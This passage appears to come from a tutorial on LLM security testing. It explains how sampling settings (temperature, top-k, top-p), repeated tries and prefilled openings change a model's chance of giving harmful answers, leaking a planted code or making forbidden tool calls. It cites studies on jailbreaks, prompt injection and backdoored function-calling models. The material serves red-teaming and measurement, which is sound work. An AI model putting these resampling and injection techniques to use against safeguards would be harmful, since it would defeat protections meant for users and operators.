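A related problem, which Siu and colleagues call capability misuse, can occur without an attacker. In their example, a user asks a cooking assistant for recipes, and it looks up the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. The assistant has permission to read the records, but the task doesn't require them. The same lookup could be appropriate in a conversation about medical advice, so a fixed list of permissions can't distinguish the two cases. Siu and colleagues note that people have to write such policies by hand and that they work poorly when permissions depend on context.

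The rule also depends on the application identifying the user correctly. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) aims to keep a hijacked agent within its delegated authority, even if attackers control everything the model outputs. It assumes that the permission checks are correct and that the system has established who is making each request. The stolen cookie in Quarkslab's case breaks the second assumption, because a server that receives an administrator's cookie will allow whatever an administrator may do, however carefully it checks permissions.

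Permission rules can contain mistakes too. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when the company gave the compiler the right to write to the directory. As the company added exceptions, its rule for opening a file grew to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission risked making a safe program unsafe, and programs in legitimate use broke whenever the company added a restriction.

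An early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"). A simple test of whether an amount exceeds the limit returns "no" for NaN, so the payment passes. The corrected version requires a finite number between zero and the limit. It refused all 48 hostile inputs in Mellafe Zuvic's test set, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and adapted its next attempt.

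These tests can't rule out a gap nobody thought to look for, but a check in ordinary code is much easier to test than a model. The garden shop's developer can log in as one customer and call each function directly with another customer's order numbers, without using the model.

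## How temperature, top-k and top-p choose the next token

A model may refuse a request nine times and grant it on the tenth, whereas a permission check in ordinary code gives the same answer every time. Temperature, top-k and top-p control how the software picks each token, which causes much of this variation. These settings don't change the model, so anyone who knows the token probabilities can calculate their effect by hand.

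Suppose a customer asks the garden shop's bot how to kill a neighbour's tree in secret, and the model gives these invented probabilities for the first token of the reply:

- "Sorry": 0.90
- "Unfortunately": 0.06
- "Sure": 0.03
- something else: 0.01

Replies that begin with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" are refusals. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all replies beginning with "Sure", and no others, go on to name a method, and that "something else" is a single token.

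### Temperature

For each token in its vocabulary, the model first computes a score known as a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If uᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, then

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's own probabilities, pᵢ. Since exp(uᵢ / T) is exp(uᵢ) raised to the power 1/T, the same rule can also be written as

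P(i) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software in effect squares each probability and divides by the sum of the squares. For "Sure", that gives 0.0009 / 0.8146, or about 0.001.

| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
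| 1.5 | 0.759 | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.038 |

Temperature changes the ratios between tokens' probabilities but never the tokens' ranking. For example, "Sorry" is 30 times as probable as "Sure" at T = 1, 900 times at T = 0.5 and about 10 times at T = 1.5.

A higher temperature helps the attacker here only because the most probable opening is a refusal. Suppose a role-play prompt had raised the probability of "Sure" to 0.55 and left "Sorry" at 0.45. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would lower the chance of an answer from 55 to 53 percent. Greedy decoding would give an answer every time.

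Setting T = 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so software instead takes the most probable token at each step, which is called greedy decoding. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, does this for any temperature below 0.00001. Greedy decoding makes a prompt easier to check. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) points out that it yields one reply per prompt, whereas sampling from the 10 most probable tokens at each step allows up to 10ⁿ replies of n tokens.

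Treating "something else" as one token hides a problem with high temperatures. Together AI, a company that hosts models, puts the size of a vocabulary at about 200,000 tokens. If 10,000 of them shared the remaining 0.01 equally, each would have a probability of one in a million at T = 1. At T = 1.5, their combined probability would rise to 0.46, so nearly half of the replies would start with a more or less random token. The probability of "Sure" would rise to only 0.044, instead of the 0.079 calculated with "something else" as one token.

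### Top-k and top-p

Top-k and top-p both cut off this tail of improbable tokens. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used models to write stories in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*. Searching for the most probable text produced stock phrases and repetition, and sampling from the whole vocabulary let in very unlikely words that could spoil what followed. They therefore sampled from only the 10 most probable words at each step and tuned the temperature separately for each model.

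In general, top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and gives all others a probability of zero. The kept probabilities then add up to less than 1, so the software divides each of them by their sum, a step called renormalization. If V is the set of kept tokens,

P′(i) = P(i) / Σⱼ∈V P(j) for every token i in V, and 0 for the rest.

The drawback is that k stays the same whatever the context. After "my favourite plant is", dozens of next words make sense, but after "once upon a" there is really only one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, observed that a small k makes text bland in the first kind of context, while a large k admits bad candidates in the second and renormalization then makes them more probable. Their alternative, nucleus sampling, is now usually called top-p. It takes V to be the smallest set of tokens for which

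Σⱼ∈V P(j) ≥ p,

and renormalizes in the same way. The set is small when the model is confident and large when many tokens are plausible.

With T = 1 and top-k set to 3, "Sure" remains a candidate and its probability becomes 0.03 / 0.99, still about 0.030. With top-p set to 0.95, "Sorry" alone doesn't reach the threshold, but "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" together have 0.96, so the software stops there and the probability of "Sure" drops to zero. With top-p set to 0.97, the software would need a third token, and "Sure" would be back at 0.030.

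Both rules can therefore block a harmful opening completely by excluding it, which temperature can't do at any value above 0. But if the opening falls within the cutoff, they can make it more likely. In the version with 10,000 improbable tokens, top-k 3 at T = 1.5 removes the tail and nearly doubles the probability of "Sure", from 0.044 to 0.082.

### The order of the steps

Software that offers all three settings has to apply them in some order. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that applying temperature first can change the result of top-p but not of top-k. Any positive temperature keeps the tokens in the same ranking, so the top k stay the same. But temperature changes the running total of probabilities that top-p uses, so it can change how many tokens top-p keeps.

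If the software applies temperature first, "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" have a combined probability of only 0.884 at T = 1.5, so it must also keep "Sure" to reach the top-p threshold of 0.95. If it applies top-p first, the two refusals reach the threshold with their original probabilities, so it discards "Sure", whose probability then stays at zero at any temperature.

| Settings | "Sure", temperature first | "Sure", cutoff first |
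|---|---|---|
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1.1, top-p 0.95 | 0.040 | 0 |
| T = 1.5, top-p 0.95 | 0.082 | 0 |
| T = 1.5, top-k 3 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

When temperature is applied first, the probability of "Sure" jumps from zero to about 4 percent at a temperature of roughly 1.07, where the combined probability of the two refusals falls below 0.95.

Common programs apply these settings in different orders. vLLM and the engine described in *Sampling parameters* apply temperature first, then top-k and top-p. llama.cpp, which many learners use to run models at home, applies top-k before top-p and temperature last by default, according to *llama-server*, Debian's manual page for the llama.cpp server. Google Cloud says that Gemini models that accept these settings apply top-k, then top-p, then temperature.

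llama.cpp's default values are a temperature of 0.80, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.95. A learner who raised only the temperature would never see "Sure" in the toy example, because top-p would already have removed it. Switching top-p off wouldn't help either. llama.cpp also has a rule called min-p, which, as Mintlify explains, drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest one. The default fraction is 0.05, so the limit is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, and "Sure" has only 0.030. The learner might wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect on the model's refusals. llama.cpp lets users change the order, so a test report should give the program and the order along with the settings.

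Some recent commercial models don't offer these controls. Google tells developers that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, and that later models will return an error if a request includes them. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 ignores them too, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The companies' own software still has to pick tokens, so replies can still vary even when users can't change the settings.

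### Fifty tries

A single message has only a 3 percent chance of success, but the chat window lets the customer ask again. The best-of-K success rate, 1 − (1 − p)^K, is the chance of at least one success in K tries, where p is the chance of success on each try. The formula assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which real ones rarely are. Setting the rate to one half and solving for K gives the number of tries an attacker needs for an even chance, ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

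| Temperature | Chance per try | At least one success in 50 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5% | About 630 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 78% | 23 |
| 1.5 | 0.079 | 98% | 9 |

When K × p is small, the chance of at least one success is close to K × p, so at T = 0.5 doubling the number of tries nearly doubles the risk. At T = 1.5 the attacker has almost certainly succeeded by the fiftieth try, and further tries add little. The order in which the software applies temperature and top-p can matter even more than the temperature. With T = 1.5 and top-p 0.95, fifty tries have a 99 percent chance of success if temperature is applied first, and no chance if top-p is applied first.

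### How much depends on the opening

The toy example puts the whole decision in the first token, which was close to true for the chat models of 2023 and early 2024. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96.1 percent of the replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7 percent of its replies with "I am unable".

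The researchers also tested the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When they made each reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. The base model had learned from ordinary writing that a text that opens with an apology rarely continues with instructions. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings likely.

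To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the trained and base models' predictions at each position. If a(i) and b(i) are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to token i, the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σᵢ a(i) × log(a(i) / b(i)),

is zero where the two models agree and grows as they differ. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. After a harmful opening, the trained model continued much as the base model would have. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50 percent as they supplied more.

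Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write model replies for training hardly ever start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In the later stage, which rewards the model for its own replies, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets little training in how to recover from a harmful opening. This also explains why random sampling can work as an attack. If the settings let the model sample something other than its usual refusal, it is unlikely to refuse later in the reply.

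Safety training can teach a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which made their model more resistant to several attacks, including random sampling. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared how strongly a staged training method and the standard one suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one.

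A model that continues a harmful reply may still have the information it needs to stop. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly the further the reply had gone. Its internal state at the reply's own tokens was a much weaker signal.

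The toy example can include this by giving each opening its own chance of ending in a harmful answer. If that chance is a after either refusal, b after "Sure" and c after something else, then at T = 1

P(success) = 0.96a + 0.03b + 0.01c.

So far, b has been 1 and the other two values 0. If the model went on to refuse in half of the replies that begin with "Sure", b would be 0.5, the chance per try would fall to 0.015, and fifty tries would succeed 53 percent of the time instead of 78. But a can matter too, since some replies open with a refusal and then give the harmful content anyway. If one refusal in a hundred did so, the chance per try would rise by almost 0.01. All three values can also change with the temperature, because the software samples every later token with the same settings.

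Models that write out a chain of thought before they answer fit the toy example less well. The visible reply may be almost certain to start with "Sorry" if the reasoning concludes that the customer wants to damage someone else's tree, or with "Sure" if it concludes that the question is for a crime novel. Sampling can still affect the reasoning, though, and the choices that matter could lie anywhere in its hundreds of tokens. Together AI advises keeping the recommended settings for such models because their performance drops noticeably with other settings, so a high temperature might also make a harmful answer less accurate.

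### Why temperature 0 doesn't always repeat

Greedy decoding makes no random choices, so the same prompt should always give the same reply. In practice the reply sometimes varies, as it did in Tensor Trust. Google Cloud describes replies at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model's logits come from many such sums. Together AI notes that a server handling several customers' requests at once can change the order of the arithmetic, so the same request may produce slightly different logits depending on what else the server is doing.

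These differences are far too small to put "Unfortunately" at 0.06 ahead of "Sorry" at 0.90. They matter when the top two tokens are almost tied, which is more likely for a borderline request or at some point in a long reply. Once a different token is chosen, every later token depends on it, and the two replies can differ widely.

Changing the software can have the same effect. A thread on vLLM's forum, *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results*, explains that vLLM and Transformers, another widely used program, can give different replies from the same model under deterministic settings. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, doesn't prevent this either, because the seed controls only the random draws, not the rounding.

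In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often refusals change between runs at temperature 0. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times each, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full one. Depending on the model, 4.9 to 12.0 percent of the requests got different labels on different runs. Some of these differences came from inconsistent judging, which alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 requests whose label changed for Qwen 2.5.

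The effect on a typical test is small. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7 percent of the time. But a prompt that fails on a test server handling one request at a time may work on the shop's live server, which handles many customers at once.

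## What changing the settings does to a single attempt

In the toy example, which used invented probabilities, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the chance that a single message about the tree would get an answer from 3 to 7.9 percent. The same change slightly lowered the chance once a role-play prompt had made "Sure" the likelier opening. Researchers have tested real models, mostly small open ones on which anyone can change all three settings, and have usually found small effects on a single attempt, with no consistent direction.

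### One-shot success across 49 settings

Chouldechova and colleagues ran the largest of these tests to check a claim by Huang and colleagues (2023) that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable than others. They sent the same 100 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They used the same 49 settings of temperature, top-k and top-p, and sampled 49 replies to each request under each setting, for a total of 240,100 replies per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the original study had stopped at 1.0. Both models date from 2023, so they are only test beds here.

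For the 13B model, the one-shot success rate stayed near 20 percent under every setting except the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, k and p. The 7B model's one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the 13B model's flat rate doesn't generalize even to another model of the same family.

The 13B model's average hid changes in both directions. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded began to do so occasionally. A tester of the garden shop's bot could see the same thing with five messages. Suppose that at T = 1 one message gets a harmful answer 95 percent of the time and the other four get one 1 percent of the time each. If the model chooses only between "Sorry" and "Sure", the temperature formula gives these results:

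| | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The strong message | 95% | 87.7% |
| Each of the four weak messages | 1% | 4.5% |
| One-shot success rate | 19.8% | 21.1% |

The one-shot rate hardly changes, although the four weak messages have become more than four times as likely to work. The best-of-49 rate would rise from 51 to 91 percent, almost entirely because of those messages.

The effect of temperature therefore depends on how likely each attack already was to work. Chan, Chan and Poh, two school students and a mentor in Singapore, found signs of this in their research project *Can LLMs Have a Fever?*, which tested four models from 2023. They combined 24 jailbreak prompts with 40 forbidden questions and sent each combination three times at five temperatures from 0 to 1. As temperature rose, attacks succeeded more often on Llama 2 and ChatGPT, where most had failed at temperature 0, and less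 often on Vicuna and Mistral, where most had succeeded.

Chan and colleagues suggest that extra variation mainly turns harmful replies into refusals when most replies at temperature 0 are harmful, and refusals into harmful replies when most are refusals. The temperature formula supports this for a single prompt but is a less reliable guide to a whole set of prompts, because a low average can come from a few attacks that nearly always work and many that almost never do, as with the five messages. The project also counted any reply containing a swear word as a success, so a model that swears more at high temperatures would look easier to jailbreak.

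Later tests have mostly found little change. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sent plain harmful requests to three small models at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. With one reply per request, the requests succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 16 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 12 percent at the other two. The rate for Gemma 3 1B went from 8 to 7 percent, and the rate for the third model stayed at 1 percent. In the persona experiments by Park and colleagues, the pattern across temperatures varied by attack.

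*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports jailbreak success rates between 46 and 56 percent on GPT-5.4, a newer commercial model, at five temperatures from 0 to 1, with no trend. Each rate comes from only 50 tries. Comparing two samples of that size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 28 points, so this result makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

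### Less consistent replies

Temperature has a much clearer effect on how consistently a model refuses. Larsen repeated the test of 876 harmful requests at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, again running each request five times with different random seeds. Including the earlier test, the models gave 70,080 replies across four temperatures. Top-k and top-p were off, so they couldn't mask the effect of temperature. The table shows the share of requests whose label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once in five runs at the same temperature.

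| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, changed verdicts were more than four times as common at temperature 1 as at temperature 0. Yet in the analysis of all four models, the share of full answers was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent. Larsen suggests that replies at high temperatures may be less coherent and fail to address the request, which would not make the model safer in any useful sense.

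The two results are compatible because a verdict can change in either direction. If a model refuses a request in all five runs at temperature 0 but answers it in one of five at temperature 1, the verdict becomes less stable and the model less safe. If it answers in all five runs at temperature 0 but only four of five at temperature 1, the verdict becomes less stable by the same amount, but the model gives one fewer harmful answer.

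Many of the changes were also small. Across all 20 settings, the label changed for an average of 24.9 percent of requests. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average fell to 11.4 percent, so for more than half of those requests the model only moved between refusing and giving a partial answer.

Larsen sorted the requests to Llama 3.1 8B by keyword and found that the instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Of the 112 requests about copyright, 89.3 percent were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. The model answered the copyright requests in full 45.9 percent of the time, so it was often about equally likely to answer in full or not, which is when random sampling matters most. The question about the neighbour's tree could be a similar borderline case for some models, since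 gardeners have legitimate reasons to kill trees.

Larsen tested requests without jailbreaks on models with at most 12 billion parameters. Verdicts might change more often than in those tests with a jailbreak that makes a model about equally likely to comply or refuse, and less often with one that almost always works.

### Randomness in the judge

A language model used as a judge also has a temperature. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, varied it separately from the attacked model's temperature. They ran four automated attacks, including PAIR and a tree search, against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

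Changing the attacked model's temperature from 0 to 1 moved the success rate by at most 18 percentage points, and different attacks did best at different temperatures. The researchers also varied this temperature earlier, while the attack was still searching for a working prompt. This made no consistent difference for the smaller models, but for the 70B model the success rate rose mildly with temperature, by at most 18 points.

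The judge's temperature mattered more. Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge called it harmful a set number of times in a row, up to ten. With the judge at temperature 0, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave the same success rate as requiring one. Raising the judge's temperature to 1 lowered the measured rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop was for Crescendo, an attack that builds up over several messages. Its success rate fell from 86 to 32 percent when ten verdicts were required.

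Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row magnifies the effect of small inconsistencies in the judge. If a judge calls a borderline reply harmful 90 percent of the time, the chance that all ten verdicts are harmful is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Requiring only one verdict would reduce the effect of the judge's randomness, but it would also count more chance verdicts as successes.

The percentages are weaker evidence of the size of these effects than they appear. The results section mentions an evaluation set of 10 prompts, but the appendix gives 1,000. With 10 prompts and five runs of each attack, a difference of 18 percentage points would be nine results out of 50, which could easily be chance.

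Setting the judge to temperature 0 makes its verdicts more repeatable, but the judge can still repeat a mistake. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 replies. Llama labelled 1,955 as full answers and Claude labelled 2,915, including 940 that Llama had labelled as refusals. Switching the judge from Llama to Claude would have raised the measured share of full answers from 5.6 to 8.3 percent. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1, and when Qwen 2.5 had produced exactly the same text twice, Claude gave the two copies different labels 3.61 percent of the time.

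Judging errors can also create a temperature effect where there is none. Suppose the true success rate is 20 percent at both a low and a high temperature, and the judge recognises 90 percent of the real successes. At the low temperature, it wrongly counts 5 percent of the failures as successes. At the high temperature, the failures are more rambling and it wrongly counts 15 percent of them. The measured rates are then

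0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22 percent and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 30 percent.

The 8-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues report a similar problem with Huang and colleagues' judge, which labelled some replies as harmful when they contained only special tokens. Huang and colleagues had to filter these replies out. A tester who compares settings should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts at each setting, because its accuracy at the default setting may not hold at the others.

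### What a search can reach

Lin and colleagues searched the possible replies for a harmful one that was not too improbable, rather than sampling replies and counting the harmful ones. They tested 128 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Under top-k sampling, they found such a reply for more than 90 percent of the prompts, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Under the model's default settings, with top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6, they found one for 24 percent.

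When the model gives a refusal a high probability, top-p may leave the search only one token to choose from, whereas top-k at 5 always leaves four others. With top-k, the search can therefore pick an unlikely token each time the model is about to refuse, and it often ends up with a harmful reply.

A customer who sends one message gets a single sampled reply, not the result of a search like this, so rare tokens remain unlikely to appear. Lin and colleagues accepted replies down to about one ten-thousandth of the probability of a typical reply of the same length. A figure above 90 percent therefore means that a harmful reply exists for nearly every prompt, but gives very little indication of how often a customer would see one.

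For comparison, they also sampled replies at random under the default settings until they had processed as many tokens as the search. This found harmful replies for 11.7 percent of the prompts, less than half as many as the search did, and even that took many samples per prompt.

Two details make the contrast between top-k and top-p less certain. The search had ten minutes per prompt, and under the default settings it ran out of time on 69.5 percent of prompts, some of which may have harmful replies that a longer search would find. The probability threshold also depends on the settings. If top-k spreads the probability over more tokens, a typical reply becomes less probable, and the search may then accept less probable harmful replies.

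A model can look safe under one setting and still be able to produce the harmful reply. For 30 of the 128 prompts, the search failed under the default settings but succeeded under the others. Lin and colleagues think this supports the idea that safety training can fit a model too closely to its default settings. A defence called latent adversarial training can reduce the problem. On a model trained this way, the search found no harmful replies under the default settings, and under top-k with k at 5 it found them for only 2.3 percent of the prompts.

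### Injection, secrets and tool calls

All of these studies measure harmful replies, with or without a jailbreak, but none tests whether a customer can override a developer's instructions or get a bot to make a forbidden function call. A few other tests come closer to measuring that.

*The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) tested indirect injection on models that recommend wireless earbuds from 40 documents, one of which contained a hidden instruction to recommend a particular product. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 changed how often the models recommended that product by at most 8 percentage points. When the document containing the instruction was lengthened, GPT-4o mini recommended the product 52 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 53 percent at 0.3. The choice of model mattered far more than the temperature. At both temperatures, the instruction made GPT-4o mini recommend the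 product more often and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less often.

*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studied papers containing hidden instructions to make an AI reviewer give a good rating. Most of its tests used a temperature of 0.9. When the researchers lowered the temperature for one model, DeepSeek-Chat, on 50 papers, the attack remained just as effective. Both studies concern text from third parties, so they are only indirect evidence about what a customer can do by typing into a chat window.

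The closest test to extracting a planted password is in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). The researchers trained models to keep a secret, such as the user's gender or a hidden rule about how to reply, and had an auditor try to discover it. Higher temperatures slightly increased the auditor's success, which the paper attributes to less coherent replies. For instance, the model with the hidden rule would ignore a direct question and follow the rule instead, which revealed the rule. FERN20 is harder to expose this way, because an attacker needs the exact code and a confused reply may garble it.

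*SilentCall* (2026) compared models secretly trained to make malicious function calls with models trained on clean data. The clean models made no malicious calls at any temperature from 0 to 2. Nobody tried to persuade them to make one, so the test shows only that randomness by itself didn't produce such calls.

Randomness may even hinder an attack that needs exact output. Suppose a forbidden call to the order function takes 20 tokens, and at T = 1 the correct token has a probability of 0.99 at each step, with one wrong alternative. The model then writes the whole call correctly 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). At T = 1.5, the probability of each correct token falls to about 0.955, and the model completes the call correctly only 40 percent of the time. The attacker therefore gains from the higher temperature only if it makes the model start the call more than twice as often, and only if there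 is no correct ownership check, which blocks the call at any temperature.

### Testing a setting in a practice system

A learner can test these effects on a copy of the garden shop's bot that runs at home. Suppose two of ten messages asking for FERN20 get the code at a temperature of 0.5, and five of ten do at a temperature of 1. The rate has more than doubled, but ten messages at each setting are too few to prove much.

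Fisher's exact test shows why. Seven of the 20 replies contained the code. If the temperature made no difference, those seven could have fallen in any of 77,520 equally likely combinations among the 20. In 13,560 of the combinations, two or fewer of them fall in the first group of ten. In another 13,560, two or fewer fall in the second group. The chance of a split at least as uneven as the learner's is

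(13,560 + 13,560) / 77,520 ≈ 0.35.

A result like this would turn up in about one test in three even if the temperature had no effect. Researchers commonly treat a difference as real only if that probability is below 0.05, or one in 20.

The learner can work out in advance how many tries are needed. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the approximate number of tries per setting is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

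The factor 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent.

| Rates to tell apart | Tries needed per setting |
|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | About 36 |
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
| 20% and 25% | About 1,090 |
| 3% and 7.9%, as in the toy example | About 330 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,310 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tries. In a similar calculation, Paeng found that detecting a 14-point gap, between 34 and 20 percent, would take about 160 tries per condition. The study had used 50, which was too few to establish whether the gap was real.

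The tries also need to use different messages. At temperature 0, sending one message 290 times mostly produces the same reply, so the measured rate will be close to either 0 or 100 percent. That rate applies only to that message, whereas a comparison of temperatures should cover the range of messages an attacker might send. The messages should differ by more than a word or two, because close variants tend to succeed or fail together.

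Sending every message under both settings makes the settings easier to compare. The learner can then ignore messages that leaked the code under both or neither, since these don't show which setting is worse, and look only at those that leaked it under one. Suppose 30 messages did so, 21 of them at the higher temperature. If the settings were equally risky, each of the 30 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would occur about 4 percent of the time.

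One reply per message is enough for this comparison, but not to show that the temperature changed the result for any particular message. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) dealt with the same problem when testing whether small changes to a prompt make generated code less secure. At a temperature of 0.8, a changed result might only have been sampling noise, so the researchers drew ten replies to every version of every prompt. Larsen's results also show that the number of replies should increase with temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of five runs 95.1 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 90.3 percent at 1. With three replies, the figures were 97.4 and 94.8 percent.

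Trying many settings makes a false alarm more likely. If a learner compares 49 settings with the default, none of them matters, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or 92 percent. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position i, that is no greater than 0.05 × i / m. That comparison and all those before it count as findings, which keeps the expected share of false findings at 5 percent or less. A simpler approach is to pick the most interesting setting from a first test and test it again with new messages.

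The learner should change one setting at a time and keep everything else the same, starting a new chat for each message. They should also alternate between the settings so that a software update or a busy server affects both equally. Replies can vary even at temperature 0. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at that temperature, replies matched exactly 98.5 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

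A program that searches each reply for FERN20 has no temperature setting, so it always gives the same result for the same reply. The learner should still read some of the failures at each setting and count garbled replies separately from refusals, because leaks can drop when the bot stops making sense, even if it isn't refusing more often.

Anyone testing refusals has to check that the requests are really forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from another study and found that answering only one of them would clearly break the company's policy. A model may answer harmless requests at every temperature, so including them makes it harder to see a change in the rest.

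*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) is a good example of how to report such a test. It compares eight jailbreak methods on 50 requests and lists settings for two of its three models, including temperature (0.8), top-k (40), top-p (0.9) and the random seed. It reports one-shot results separately from best-of-K results and doesn't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

When a test finds no clear difference, the learner should report how large a difference it could have missed. Suppose the learner sends 290 messages at each temperature, and 20 percent leak the code at the lower one and 22 percent at the higher one. If the two groups are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 9. The learner can say that the higher temperature probably doesn't add more than 9 points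 to the success rate of a single message, but can't say that it has no effect.

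## What the settings do when an attack is repeated

A higher temperature usually does little to help a customer who attacks the garden shop's bot with a single message. But a customer who can retry needs only one success, and a program can send the message thousands of times. A setting that raises the chance of success per try from 0.1 to 1 percent would hardly show up in a one-shot test. Over 100 independent tries, it raises the chance of at least one success from 10 to 63 percent.

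### One easy goal and one hard goal

Suppose each message asking for the pirate poem works 30 percent of the time, and each one asking for FERN20 works 0.1 percent of the time. The average chance per try is about 15 percent. Putting that average into the repeated-trial formula, 1 − (1 − p)^K, gives a result that is far too high.

| Tries per goal | Poem | FERN20 | True average | Formula applied to the average chance |
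|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 97% | 1% | 49% | 80% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 55% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 82% | Nearly 100% |

After ten tries the attacker almost certainly has the poem, so nearly all remaining failures are failures to get the code. The average success rate then barely rises until the number of tries reaches the hundreds. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, the true average for more than one try is lower than the formula's result.

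With many goals, these steps merge into a smooth, slow curve. If the goals' chances of success per try are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after K tries is 1 / (K + 1), so it takes 99 tries to reach 1 percent. For a single goal with a 50 percent chance per try, seven tries are enough.

### The dispute over how success grows

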